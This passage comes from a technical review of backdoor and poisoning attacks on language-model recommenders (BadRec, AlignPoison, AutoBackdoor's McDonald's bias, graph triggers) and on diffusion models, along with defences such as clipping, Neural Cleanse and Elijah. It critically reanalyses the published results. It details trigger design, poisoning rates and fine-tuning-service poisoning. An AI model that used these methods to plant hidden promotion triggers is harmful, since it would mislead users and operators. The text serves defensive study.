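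Langford and colleagues tested another defence that leaves the suspect program in place and adds a small trainable layer before the classifier and another after it. The first layer distorts the picture slightly, so the detector no longer receives the exact pattern that activates it. This disrupted their backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but the backdoors remained in the program, and another, unknown pattern might still activate them. The defence does not transfer directly to a gate that reads token numbers, because a token either matches the trigger or does not.

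Replacing the code is the most reliable remedy. Loading the weights into a trusted implementation of the same architecture removes the gate and leaves the steering vector unused. For an image generator, replacing the text encoder's program may be enough. Replacing code does not remove a backdoor in the weights, such as one from EvilEdit or BadT2I, and an attacker could put backdoors in both the code and the weights of the same model.

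The trusted implementation also has to be the one that runs. Childress and colleagues describe attacks in which a compromised compiler or export tool adds the backdoor after source code review. A user who exports a clean model with such a tool would get a backdoored one, and would have to inspect the exported graph or the compiled program to detect the backdoor.

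## Poisoning experiments on language-model recommenders

The known backdoor attacks on language-model recommenders poison the training data rather than alter the program. Shops and video platforms retrain their models on what users click or buy, so an attacker who controls some user accounts can supply training examples.

### Marked titles and fake users

In BadRec, Ning and colleagues tried to make a recommender choose any item whose title contains a trigger, whatever the user's tastes. They released the work as a preprint in April 2025, and *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* published a version in 2026. The preprint gives the example of an engineer at Amazon who plants a backdoor with the trigger "5v" and tells retailers about it for money. A retailer then renames a camera "Camera_5v", and the system recommends it to as many people as possible. Ning and colleagues also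 mention smaller companies that outsource training or build on an open model, which gives outsiders a similar opportunity.

The attacker adds the trigger to the titles of a few items and creates fake users who choose these items. A fake user's earlier choices are either random or copied from a real user. Each fake user supplies one training example. The input is these earlier choices and a candidate pool, and the correct answer is the item with the trigger. The developer then trains on the real and fake examples together, with the usual loss.

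The histories and chosen items vary across the fake examples, and only the trigger stays the same. The easiest way for the model to reduce its error on these examples is to pick the title containing the trigger. The attacker therefore does not need to decide during training which product to promote. A seller can later attach the trigger to a product that did not exist during training.

Unlike most of the attacks on Stable Diffusion, BadRec needs no special loss and no direct change to the weights. But the attacker has to control both user accounts and item titles. An engineer inside the company would control both, and a seller with fake accounts might too. Because a catalogue normally has one title for each item, the seller would have to show the odd titles to real customers while the system collected its training data.

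Ning and colleagues tested three types of trigger: a single Malayalam letter, the word "Ethereal" and the sentence "Dreams dance in moonlight's embrace". They put the trigger either at the end of the title or at a random position in it. In one example, LLaRA should pick *Waterloo Bridge* from a list of films, but the backdoored model picks *Braveheart* when that film's title reads "Braveheart_Ethereal". The trigger does not change the film's vector of viewing data, so the trigger evidently outweighs that vector in the model's choice.

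The experiments used data on musical artists (LastFM), films (ML1M) and computer games (STEAM). Ning and colleagues poisoned 1% of LLaRA's training data. In each test they added the trigger to one randomly chosen item in the candidate pool. With the trigger at the end of the title, they found:

| Data | Trigger | Picks marked item: clean model | Picks marked item: backdoored model | Right item without trigger: clean model | Right item without trigger: backdoored model |
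|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | Character | 7.4% | 99.2% | 47.5% | 50.4% |
| LastFM | Word | 7.4% | 99.2% | 47.5% | 50.8% |
| LastFM | Sentence | 5.7% | 100% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| ML1M | Character | 1.1% | 95.7% | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| ML1M | Word | 1.1% | 98.9% | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| ML1M | Sentence | 0% | 97.8% | 41.1% | 43.2% |
| STEAM | Character | 3.0% | 99.5% | 40.5% | 43.9% |
| STEAM | Word | 1.8% | 99.6% | 40.5% | 46.5% |
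| STEAM | Sentence | 1.5% | 99.4% | 40.5% | 43.0% |

With the trigger at a random position, the success rate was between 98.4% and 100%. The clean model sometimes picks the marked item too, because a randomly chosen candidate can happen to be the right answer. For the character trigger on LastFM, the clean model's rate was 7.4%, and the backdoor raised it by about 92 percentage points to 99.2%.

Each test list contained only one marked title. If the engineer sold the trigger to twenty camera makers, their products would often appear in the same list, and the experiments do not show which one the model would choose. A common word is also a risky trigger because a band or game could have "Ethereal" in its real name, and its sudden popularity might expose the backdoor.

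### Clean performance on about a hundred test cases

Ning and colleagues conclude that the backdoor leaves the accuracy of normal recommendations almost unchanged, but the backdoored model scored higher than the clean one in 17 of 18 comparisons across both trigger positions. There is no obvious reason why training on fake users should improve recommendations, and the size of the test sets explains part of the result.

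The preprint does not state the number of test cases, even in its appendix, but it can be worked out from the scores. The clean model's 47.54% on LastFM is 58 out of 122, and the success rate of 99.18% is 121 out of 122. The other LastFM scores also fit 122 cases or slightly fewer. The ML1M scores fit 95 cases, and the STEAM scores fit about 1,186.

The number varies slightly because the scores seem to count only answers that name an item on the list. On ML1M, the clean model named a listed film in 90 of 95 cases and the right film in 37 of those 90, which gives the reported 41.1%. The same rule slightly inflates some of the success rates. The lowest, 95.7% on ML1M, is 89 of 93 valid answers, and it would be 93.7% if all 95 cases were counted.

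For a score near 50% on 122 cases, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{122}}\approx 0.045$$

or 4.5 percentage points, so the usual 95% margin is about 9 points either way. For ML1M it is about 10 points. The rise from 47.5% to 50.4% on LastFM comes from three more correct answers. The largest gain on ML1M is from 37 correct answers to 45. Differences of this size could easily come from the choice of test cases. By the same argument, a backdoor that made the recommendations five points worse might show no loss at all in these tests. A comparison of the two models' answers case by case would be more precise, but the preprint gives only totals.

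The STEAM results are harder to dismiss because the standard error is only about 1.4 points and the backdoored models scored 2.4 to 6.9 points higher than the clean one. But all six comparisons use the same clean model, so if its training happened to go badly, every backdoored model would look good beside it. There is some sign of this, since the clean model named items that were not on the list more often than any backdoored model did, on both STEAM and ML1M. Training several clean models from different random starts would show how much the scores vary without an attack.

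The LLaRA experiments therefore rule out a large loss of clean performance but not a loss of a few points. The estimate of attack success is much more reliable, because the difference between 9 out of 122 and 121 out of 122 is too large to be due to chance, even with a small test set.

### One poisoned example in sixteen

Ning and colleagues trained TALLRec on only 16 examples, one of them poisoned. They show the results only in charts, but describe the success rate for the two recommenders as nearly 100% in most cases.

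One fake user makes up about 6% of the data in this experiment, and the headline figure of 1% applies only to LLaRA. The experiment does not show that one fake user would be enough in a shop with millions of real users, where the model would see far more ordinary examples.

A successful attack also achieves less than it does against LLaRA, because a shop would still have to rank the items that received a "Yes" and might not put the attacker's product at the top.

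### Backdoors and persuasive item text

Attackers can also mislead a language-model recommender without tampering with the model. Ning and colleagues mention CheatAgent, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, which uses a language model to find small changes to a prompt or a user's history that make a trained recommender give poor recommendations. TextSimu, another attack they mention, uses a language model to write descriptions of the attacker's item that imitate those of popular items.

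Giving the same altered text to the suspect model and a clean copy can distinguish such attacks from backdoors. If the text promotes the item in both, it exploits how recommenders normally respond to language. If it works much better on the tampered model, it is triggering a backdoor. By this test, BadRec's character trigger at the end of a LastFM title is clearly a backdoor, with 99.2% on the tampered model against 7.4% on the clean one.

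CheatAgent resembles the adversarial examples that Gu and colleagues distinguished from backdoors. TextSimu is harder to classify. Ning and colleagues list it under poisoning attacks, which alter the training data, but they describe only persuasive text, with no trigger that activates a hidden behaviour. By that description, TextSimu is not a backdoor even if the recommender later trains on the text.

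A developer could remove a BadRec backdoor by training a new model on clean data. But the new model might still favour items with attractive descriptions, which could leave it vulnerable to text like TextSimu's.

### A popular product as the trigger

AlignPoison, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, changes no text. The trigger is a popular item in the user's history, and the target is an obscure item that the attacker wants to sell. A seller of hose clamps, for example, might want the shop to recommend them to everyone who has just bought a particular best-selling measuring tool.

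The attacker can add a limited number of fake user histories to the training data, see the catalogue and ask the recommender for suggestions. They cannot see the model's weights, the program that turns items into codes or the histories of real users. They can still choose a suitable trigger, because shops and video platforms publish lists of their most popular items. The experiments used triggers from the 20 most popular items and targets from the least popular 20%.

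Each invented history contains a few items, then the trigger, then the target. After the developer retrains the model on the poisoned data, it should recommend the target to real users whose latest choice was the trigger. These users activate the backdoor through ordinary shopping, without further action by the attacker.

In one published example, a customer had bought cutting oil, a digital angle gauge and a digital caliper. The caliper was the trigger and a metal clamp was the target. The clean model did not include the clamp in its top 50 recommendations. After an attack with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the model ranked the clamp first for the same purchase history.

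Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the trigger item was necessary. They created fake histories from random items and put the target at the end. In a second version they inserted the trigger just before the target. They used two sets of Amazon data, on industrial and office products, and a set of short videos called MicroLens. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the share of triggered test histories with the target in the top ten changed as follows:

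| Data | Rise without the trigger item in the fake histories | Rise with the trigger item |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.1 points | 43.3 points |
| Office | 0.0 points | 33.5 points |
| MicroLens | 1.3 points | 9.8 points |

Both versions used the same poisoning rate and put the target at the end of every fake history. The extra appearances of the target therefore had little effect on their own, and the model had to learn that the target follows the trigger.

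Zhang and colleagues argue that the attack does not simply overwhelm the data, because the triggers already occur hundreds or thousands of times in real histories. This argument is weaker for the targets, which originally appear only one to five times each on MicroLens. Obscure products are easy targets partly because there is so little real data about them. The training set contains about 37,800 interactions, so a poisoning rate of 1% means at most about 380 fake histories. If the attacker divided these equally among 20 targets, each would gain about 19 appearances, and most of what the model learned about it would come from the attacker.

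### The choice of invented histories

Zhang and colleagues then asked which items should come before the trigger. A random sequence of products may not resemble anything a real customer would buy, so their method favours sequences of widely recommended items. It also favours sequences after which the clean model already tends to suggest the trigger. They call this property decoding alignment, because the invented history agrees with what the model would generate, or decode, anyway. Real customers who reach the trigger are then more likely to have histories like the attacker's examples.

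They compared this method with random items and with three older ways of creating fake histories, and gave all of them the same trigger and target. The random items were often the strongest competitor. The rises, in percentage points, were:

| Data | Poisoning rate | Top 5: random items | Top 5: AlignPoison | Top 10: random items | Top 10: AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.5% | 18.9 | 33.1 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
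| Industrial | 1% | 33.7 | 46.3 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office | 0.5% | 14.3 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office | 1% | 31.5 | 29.6 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens | 0.5% | 9.5 | 21.5 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens | 1% | 7.4 | 22.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

AlignPoison clearly did better than random items on the industrial products and the videos. On the office products at 1%, however, random items did slightly better in the top five and about equally well in the top three (25.8 points against AlignPoison's 25.7) and the top ten. The choice of items seems to matter less for the office products once the attacker can add enough fake histories.

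The evidence that decoding alignment explains the effect is mixed. On the office products at 0.5%, histories chosen for alignment alone gave a rise of 11.2 points in the top three, only slightly more than the 10.0 points for random items. The full method, which also accounts for item popularity, gave a rise of 16.6 points.

Some of the differences may be due to chance. More poisoned data should normally help the attacker, but with random items on MicroLens, doubling the poisoning rate reduced the rise in the top ten from 11.3 to 9.8 points. One of the older methods fell from 11.5 to 5.0 points on the office products. The paper does not give margins of error or the number of triggered histories used for testing. For two of the older methods, all twenty scores on the industrial products are multiples of 1/75, which would fit a test set of 75 cases. AlignPoison's scores do not follow this pattern.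 If the test set was that small, each case would change a score by 1.3 points, and only the larger gaps in the table would be meaningful.

The attack also worked with a second language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On MicroLens at 0.5%, the rise in the top ten was 18.7 points, compared with 13.6 for random items. Both language models were small, with one to two billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also tried linking one trigger to several targets. On MicroLens at 0.5%, this reduced the rise in the top ten from 23.2 to 20.1 points. At least in this test, several sellers could therefore share a popular trigger with only a moderate loss for each.

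### Recommendations without the trigger item

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their main measure whether the promotion depends on the trigger, because the measure covers only histories that end with the trigger. The target could also have become more common in other users' recommendations. They prepared a set of histories without the trigger that could be used to test this, but they report no promotion rates for that set.

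What they do report is how often each model found the item that a user really chose next, for histories that did not end with a trigger. The share of correct items in the top ten was:

| Data | Clean model | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Office | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| MicroLens | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Zhang and colleagues call the decline on MicroLens minor. It is only one or two points in absolute terms, but a fall from 0.06 to 0.04 means that the recommender lost about a third of its correct answers. Rounding makes the exact loss uncertain, and the gains on the industrial products suggest that scores also move by a point or two for other reasons. As with BadRec, the data show only that any damage to clean performance is small compared with the effect of the trigger, not that there is none.

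AlignPoison's rise of 52 points on the industrial products came on a harder task than BadRec's 99%. BadRec's marked item is always in the short list the model picks from, while AlignPoison's target competes with a whole catalogue, which has at least 3,000 items for the Amazon data. However, AlignPoison's target only needs to reach the top ten, whereas LLaRA has to name BadRec's marked item as its single answer.

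### A chat model that favours a brand

People also ask general chat models for recommendations, without a stored history or a candidate pool. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such models to name McDonald's when a question contains the words "fast food", a test they call BiasRec. Their main aim was to automate the attack by having a language-model agent choose the trigger and write the poisoned questions and answers.

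They mixed 1,000 ordinary questions and answers with between 10 and 200 poisoned ones. They describe 200 as a rate of 20%, although it is 16.7% of the whole training set. The test consisted of 50 new questions with the trigger, and the attack succeeded if the answer mentioned the brand in a meaningful way. The success rates were:

| Model | 10 poisoned examples | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
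| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 60.7% | 66.1% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
| Mistral (7B) | 46.3% | 74.1% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 30.8% | 62.8% | 82.5% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.1% | – | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 99.9% |

Li and colleagues had no access to the weights of the two GPT models, so they uploaded the poisoned data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack can therefore work even when the customer supplies only data. However, it changes only the customer's own fine-tuned copy, so other users of GPT-4o would not be affected.

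These results don't show how often an unpoisoned model mentions McDonald's, which is the most important comparison. Any chat model might name the best-known fast-food chain when someone asks about fast food. A mention also doesn't mean that the model favors McDonald's, since the answer could list several chains. The raw rates therefore probably exaggerate the effect of the attack, especially with only 10 poisoned examples. The rise from 31% to 95% for Qwen is better evidence because only the amount of poisoned data changed.

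With 50 questions and one answer to each, every score should be a multiple of 2%, but most are not. The scores may be averages of several runs, but the description of the test does not explain this.

The agent's triggers were not always the most effective. With 100 poisoned examples, a fixed phrase at the start of the question succeeded 98.3% of the time on Llama, compared with 89.0% for the agent's trigger. But GPT-4 judged the agent's questions to be more natural.

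"Fast food" is also a strange trigger for a secret backdoor, because everyone who asks about the subject activates it. This makes the attack more like hidden advertising than like BadRec, which uses a secret mark that only paying sellers would know. Li and colleagues measured clean performance with general questions on other subjects, so their test would not detect worse advice about fast food. EvilEdit's stop-sign backdoor had the same problem.

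### One fake user in a graph recommender

Promotion backdoors do not depend on language models. In *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) attacked a recommender that represents users and items as points in a network and links each user to the items they have chosen. The trigger is a single fake user linked to every item the attacker wants to promote.

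The recommender, LightGCN, gives every user and item a vector and repeatedly updates it from the vectors of its neighbours:

$$h_v^{(k)}=\sum_{u\in N(v)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\,h_u^{(k-1)}$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of the user or item $v$ after $k$ updates, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $d_v$ and $d_u$ are the numbers of connections that $v$ and its neighbour $u$ have. Suppose the fake user has 20 connections. Its vector has a weight of $1/\sqrt{5\times 20}$, or 0.1, in the update of an item with 5 connections, but only 0.01 in the update of an item with 500. Like AlignPoison, the attack should therefore move obscure items more easily than popular ones. In later updates, the change spreads to other users and items.

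An ordinary fake account would not be enough, because the attack needs a fake user whose vector is calculated from those of the target items. Li and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this, together with the recommender. They used a loss that rewarded placing the target items close to the targeted users when the trigger was present, with other terms to keep the remaining recommendations stable. The attacker therefore has to control the training, as in most of the attacks on image generators, and "one fake user" describes only the trigger.

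The researchers tested the attack with 20 target items on data from Gowalla (visits to places), Amazon (books), Yelp (local businesses) and MovieLens (films). It reached at least 99% of the targeted users, and the target items filled 71% to 92% of their top-ten recommendations. The earlier attacks used for comparison were less effective, although they added many more fake users. Those attacks rely on fake users alone, so the new attack's advantage may come partly from its control over training.

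The attack did more damage to normal recommendations than its summary suggests. Li and colleagues say that the impact stays within about 5%. Their measure is the hit rate in the top 20:

| Data | Clean recommender | Backdoored, before the fake user | Backdoored, with the fake user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.341 | 0.337 | 0.325 |
| Gowalla | 0.532 | 0.516 | 0.500 |
| Amazon | 0.201 | 0.185 | 0.171 |
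| MovieLens | 0.761 | 0.748 | 0.732 |

The largest fall is 3.3 percentage points, on Gowalla, so the claim holds in absolute terms. But the fall on Amazon, from 0.201 to 0.171, is a relative loss of 15%. The Amazon recommender loses about 8% of its hits even before anyone adds the fake user, and an operator with a clean version for comparison might notice that loss. The paper's figures for the decline are confusing because they mix absolute and relative losses in one row.

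This attack also differs from those on language models in the location of its trigger. BadRec's trigger must appear in the candidate pool of each prompt, and AlignPoison's in each user's history. In this attack, the fake user is part of the network that all recommendations share, so adding it once affects all the targeted users. Deleting that user should stop most of the promotion, but the backdoor would remain until the operator retrained or replaced the model.

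## What differs from backdoors in image classifiers

An image classifier can only output labels from a fixed list. Neural Cleanse relies on this because it searches for the smallest patch that leads to each label. Image generators and recommenders have far more possible outputs. They also differ from classifiers in where the trigger can be, how the model calculates its output and how a tester recognises a successful attack.

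### Trying every label

To test a label $y$, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, search for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The search minimises

$$\ell\big(y,\,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean pictures $x$. $A(x,m,\Delta)$ is the picture with the pattern pasted on it. The first term is small when the classifier $f$ answers $y$, and the second keeps the patch small.

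After repeating this for every label, they look for an outlier. Suppose five labels need patches of 88, 95, 100, 104 and 20 pixels. The median is 95, and the median distance from it is 7. Multiplying that distance by a standard correction factor of 1.4826 gives 10.4. The smallest patch is 75 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 75/10.4, or about 7. A patch smaller than the median counts as suspicious if its index is above 2. In the experiments, the index was above 3 for all six backdoored classifiers and below 2 for their clean counterparts. For a network that recognises 1,283 faces, the search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total.

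A plain image generator has no such list of labels. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images. A defender of a text-to-image model could search for the shortest prompt that produces each object on a list, but for a cat that prompt is "cat", which also works in a clean model. Other defences for classifiers count how many labels a reconstructed trigger changes. An, Chou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Elijah* that this count is also unavailable without labels.

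A recommender does have a list to search, which is its catalogue. At 14.6 seconds per item, searching a million products would take 169 days, and even a complete search would miss BadRec. BadRec promotes any item with the trigger in its title, so every item is about equally easy to promote and none stands out, whereas Wang and colleagues assumed that most labels have no backdoor. AlignPoison fits this assumption better because it promotes particular items. But a search might also flag innocent pairs, such as a printer and its ink, because buying a printer is a good reason to recommend ink.

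Defenders of image generators can replace the list with an assumption about the target. An and colleagues assume that the attacker wants one picture, so they check whether the outputs for a suspected trigger all look alike. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an attack, DIFF2, that leads triggered inputs to a distribution of outputs. The paper argues that these outputs may vary about as much as a clean model's, which makes the check less effective.

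### BadDiffusion and neuron pruning

Chou and colleagues tested whether disturbing a backdoored diffusion model's weights would make it generate the attacker's picture. The test comes from Adversarial Neuron Pruning, a method for classifiers based on the idea that a backdoored classifier will give the target label for every input if its weights are disturbed in the right way. They used only this part of the method and did not prune any neurons.

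The method had to change before it would run at all. The original version scales each disturbance to the size of the weight, which made the training unstable, so Chou and colleagues used absolute sizes. They then measured the mean squared error between the reconstructed picture and the true target. For a model with a 5% poisoning rate, the results after each pass were:

| Learning rate | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
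|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.106 |
| 0.0002 | 0.114 | 0.135 | 0.151 | 0.158 | 0.163 |

With the lower learning rate, the reconstruction improved for three passes, then got worse and collapsed to a black image. With the higher rate, it got worse from the start. Chou and colleagues concluded that the method is too unstable to detect backdoors in diffusion models.

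The best results also look better than they would in practice, because the researchers knew the target and could see that the third pass came closest to it. A defender would not know when to stop. If a disturbed classifier gives every input the same label, that label is at least a possible target. But a diffusion model with damaged weights can collapse to images unrelated to the backdoor, such as a black image. The experiment does not show whether removing neurons from a backdoored generator would work.

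### Who can insert the trigger

A classifier receives one input, the picture. Generators and recommenders have several, and different people control them:

| Place of the trigger | Example | Who can put it there |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed object | Post-it on a stop sign (BadNets) | Anyone who can reach the object |
| Starting noise | Grey box (BadDiffusion) | Whoever runs the sampling program |
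| Prompt | Cyrillic "o" (*Rickrolling the Artist*) | The user, or a person or tool that supplies the prompt |
| Reference picture | Van Gogh's style (Gungnir) | The user or the maker of the picture |
| Item title | "Ethereal" (BadRec) | The seller |
| User history | A best-selling product (AlignPoison) | The customer, by buying it |

An adapter such as MasqLoRA belongs in a separate category because it contains the backdoor, not the trigger.

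The item title is the most convenient place to put a trigger for an attacker who wants to make money. The seller who profits from the promotion writes the title, and the shop inserts it into the prompts of all customers who might see the product. The attacker doesn't have to interfere with a customer's account or persuade anyone to type a strange word. A sticker on a road sign also reaches the model through an object that it was going to process anyway, but putting it there means tampering with public property, while sellers change titles all the time.

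The shop has an advantage too, because it can inspect each title once, when the seller submits it, while a filter on prompts would have to check every request. Neither filter would help against AlignPoison, since its trigger is a real purchase of a normal product.

### Many steps instead of one

A classifier processes a picture once, while a diffusion model may run the same network for a thousand steps to generate one. An attacker can therefore limit the backdoor to some of these steps. Gungnir, for example, trains it only on the late steps, where a painting style is visible.

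However, the attacker also has to make the steps work together. In BadDiffusion, the network's noise estimate must contain a certain amount of the trigger at every step, about half of it in the noisiest steps. An and colleagues realised that defenders can therefore look for a pattern that reappears in the network's output when they add it to the noise, even if they don't know the target. This clue may be missing if the attacker puts the trigger in a picture instead of the starting noise, as in DIFF2.

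The intermediate steps also allow a defender to interfere before the picture is finished. Chou and colleagues discovered one way by accident. At each step, the sampler can calculate which finished picture the network's current estimate $\hat\epsilon$ implies:

$$\tilde x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Real pictures have pixel values between −1 and 1 on the model's scale. Clipping sets any value of $\tilde x_0$ outside this range to the nearest limit, and the sampler then calculates the next step from $x_t$ and the clipped picture.

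They tested clipping on CIFAR-10 with the grey box as the trigger. One target was a hat, and the other, called Corner, was a small pattern in the corner of the picture. They measured structural similarity to the target, which is 1 for identical pictures, and FID for pictures without the trigger:

| Target | Poisoning rate | Similarity without clipping | Similarity with clipping | FID without clipping | FID with clipping |
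|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 20% | 0.996 | 0.329 | 12.86 | 12.99 |
| Corner | 30% | 0.998 | 0.335 | 14.78 | 15.06 |
| Corner | 50% | 0.997 | 0.460 | 20.10 | 19.85 |
| Hat | 20% | 1.000 | 0.282 | 8.89 | 8.90 |
| Hat | 30% | 1.000 | 0.266 | 9.14 | 8.97 |
| Hat | 50% | 1.000 | 0.326 | 10.25 | 10.11 |

Clipping therefore disrupted the attack and hardly changed the quality of normal pictures. Chou and colleagues suggest that it weakens the trigger and returns the sampler to the clean process, but they leave the detailed mechanism to future work.

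The formulas for the attack support their explanation. For a pixel with a value of 0.5 in the trigger and 1 in the target, at a step where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.0001, the backdoored network's estimate leaves about half the trigger in the numerator, or roughly 0.25. Dividing this by $\sqrt{0.0001}$, or 0.01, gives about 25, which clipping reduces to 1. But the attack needs the extreme value to keep the trigger at the strength used in training.

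In the noisiest steps, a clipped picture has almost no weight in the sampler's calculation, so the trigger fades regardless of the network's output. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, about 38% of the trigger would remain after the first 100 of 1,000 steps, whereas the attacker's process would have kept about 98%. Clipping does little harm to a clean model because it rarely needs values outside the normal range.

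By the same reasoning, clipping would not help against a trigger word in a prompt, which does not shift the starting noise and so leaves no extreme values to remove. Stable Diffusion also works on a latent grid, whose values, unlike pixel values, have no fixed range to clip to. In TrojDiff, the attacker runs the sampler and could leave clipping out. Chou and colleagues warn that more advanced attacks may overcome the defence.

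### Recognising a successful attack

Anyone can see the error when a classifier labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but whether a generated picture looks enough like a watercolour is a matter of judgement, which studies usually leave to another model. The choice of that model can change the result considerably. In *BackdoorDM*, EvilEdit's success rate was 37.1% when measured with an image classifier and 61.1% when measured with GPT-4o.

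A general similarity score cannot reliably detect backdoors that change only part of a picture. In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to measure how well pictures matched their prompts. The scores clearly separated triggered from ordinary pictures for VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole picture. The scores overlapped heavily for BadT2I and EvilEdit, because replacing a dog with a cat leaves most of the scene as the user requested.

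To test a recommender for a backdoor, a tester has to know how it would have ranked the item without the attack. A clamp in eighth place could be a sign of a backdoor if a clean model ranks it 900th, but not if a clean model ranks it ninth. AlignPoison's measure includes this comparison but counts only movement across the cutoff, so in a top-ten test a rise from 11th to 10th is a full success, while a rise from 900th to 11th is not counted.

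Researchers can compare a backdoored model with a clean one because they train both. A shop that buys a recommender has no clean version of it, and would have to train one on data it trusts. Even then, some differences between the two would come from randomness in training.

### What counts as a backdoor

Wang and colleagues require a backdoor to cause "unexpected behavior" only when the trigger is present, which excludes a simple false association, such as labelling photographs of Barack Obama as Bill Gates. By this definition, EvilEdit's example of making "beautiful cat" produce an image of a gun is a backdoor. Its other example, making "stop sign" produce a speed-limit sign, is closer to a false association because the trigger is just the ordinary request for a stop sign.

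A learned connection is harder to call "unexpected" in a generator than in a classifier, because developers want generators to connect words with pictures. The attacker in Huang and colleagues' paper uses the same personalisation methods as a user who teaches Stable Diffusion a word for her dog, and the weights do not show which connection is legitimate.

Secrecy may distinguish backdoors from a model's natural weaknesses. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes that anyone might exploit natural weaknesses, while the backdoors it describes require a key known only to the malicious trainer and their associates. This distinction fits BadRec, where the engineer sells the trigger to retailers. It fits AlignPoison less well, because customers activate the backdoor by buying a best-seller. The secret there is the connection between the best-seller and the promoted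 item, not the trigger.

Intent does not settle what counts as a backdoor either. Struppek and colleagues used their attack method to make a text encoder ignore words associated with nudity, and a model's owner could use a secret trigger as a watermark. Both might count as backdoors by their mechanism but not by their purpose. How few prompts a trigger affects is easier to measure, but an obscure painter's name also affects very few and is not a backdoor.

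Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make the strongest case that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier trained on these pictures became more likely to label any picture with a hat as a cat. The training labels were all still correct, and cats in hats could have been in the data anyway. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", though nobody had planted that trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports similar natural counterparts for most types of planted backdoor.

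The argument is even stronger for generators and recommenders. A classifier that labels a dog in a hat as a cat has made a mistake. But a generator that draws a BMW whenever someone asks for a car could be doing so because of a backdoor, a paid agreement or many BMWs in the training data. Similarly, if real customers often bought a certain clamp after a certain caliper, a good recommender should learn that connection. AlignPoison plants the same connection with fake histories, so the difference lies in where the data came from.

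Khaddaj and colleagues respond by choosing an assumption that relates to the attack's success. They let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when $k$ training examples have that feature, and define the feature's strength as

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

Researchers have defined a feature's strength as the effect of adding one more training example that contains it. To illustrate the definition, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They assume that a backdoor's trigger is the strongest feature in the data, since otherwise some natural feature would make a better trigger. This assumption is reasonable for a classifier but less helpful when a user personalises a diffusion model with pictures of, say, their dog, because the dog is supposed to be the strongest feature.

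Li and colleagues propose a more practical test for text-to-image models. If a picture contains something the prompt did not ask for, they remove the parts of the prompt that the model drew correctly and generate more pictures. A backdoor's effect should remain as long as the trigger is in the prompt, while an accidental tree in the background will often disappear. A very strong bias from the training data could also produce a lasting effect, so a positive result does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. That would require evidence about the people and data behind the model, which is unnecessary for someone who only wants to avoid the behaviour.

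### What carries over from classifiers

As with BadNets, the attacker's model has to work well enough for someone to adopt it. Some of the internal signs of a backdoor are also similar. For example, *BackdoorDM* found a small group of neurons in a BadDiffusion model that reacted strongly to the trigger.

Ordinary retraining is also an unreliable way to remove the backdoor in both cases. The backdoors that An and colleagues studied survived simple fine-tuning, as did the road-sign backdoor and BadT2I's patch. Training the model to produce normal outputs when the trigger is present works better, but the defender has to find the trigger first.

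A defender does not need to find the attacker's exact trigger. In one face-recognition network, the search by Wang and colleagues found a patch that activated the backdoor even though it was less than a tenth of the size of the original trigger and in a different place. Trigger inversion can therefore be useful for generators too, provided the search has a target other than a label.

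## Defence trials that recover a noise trigger

Neural Cleanse needs labels, which a diffusion model lacks. A defender who has downloaded a diffusion model knows neither the trigger nor the target, but can run the network and read its noise estimates. When the input noise contains the trigger, a BadDiffusion network's estimates include part of it, and most methods for recovering a noise trigger start from these estimates.

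### Elijah's search

An and colleagues published the first of these methods, Elijah, in December 2023. Their program adds a candidate pattern $\tau$ to many samples of random noise, runs only the first denoising step and averages the network's estimates. The averaging cancels the random noise and leaves the part that depends on $\tau$. The program then adjusts $\tau$ to minimise

$$L(\tau)=\left\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\right]-\lambda\tau\,\right\|$$

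where $\lambda$ is the share of the trigger that a backdoored network should include in its estimate. An and colleagues set it to 0.5.

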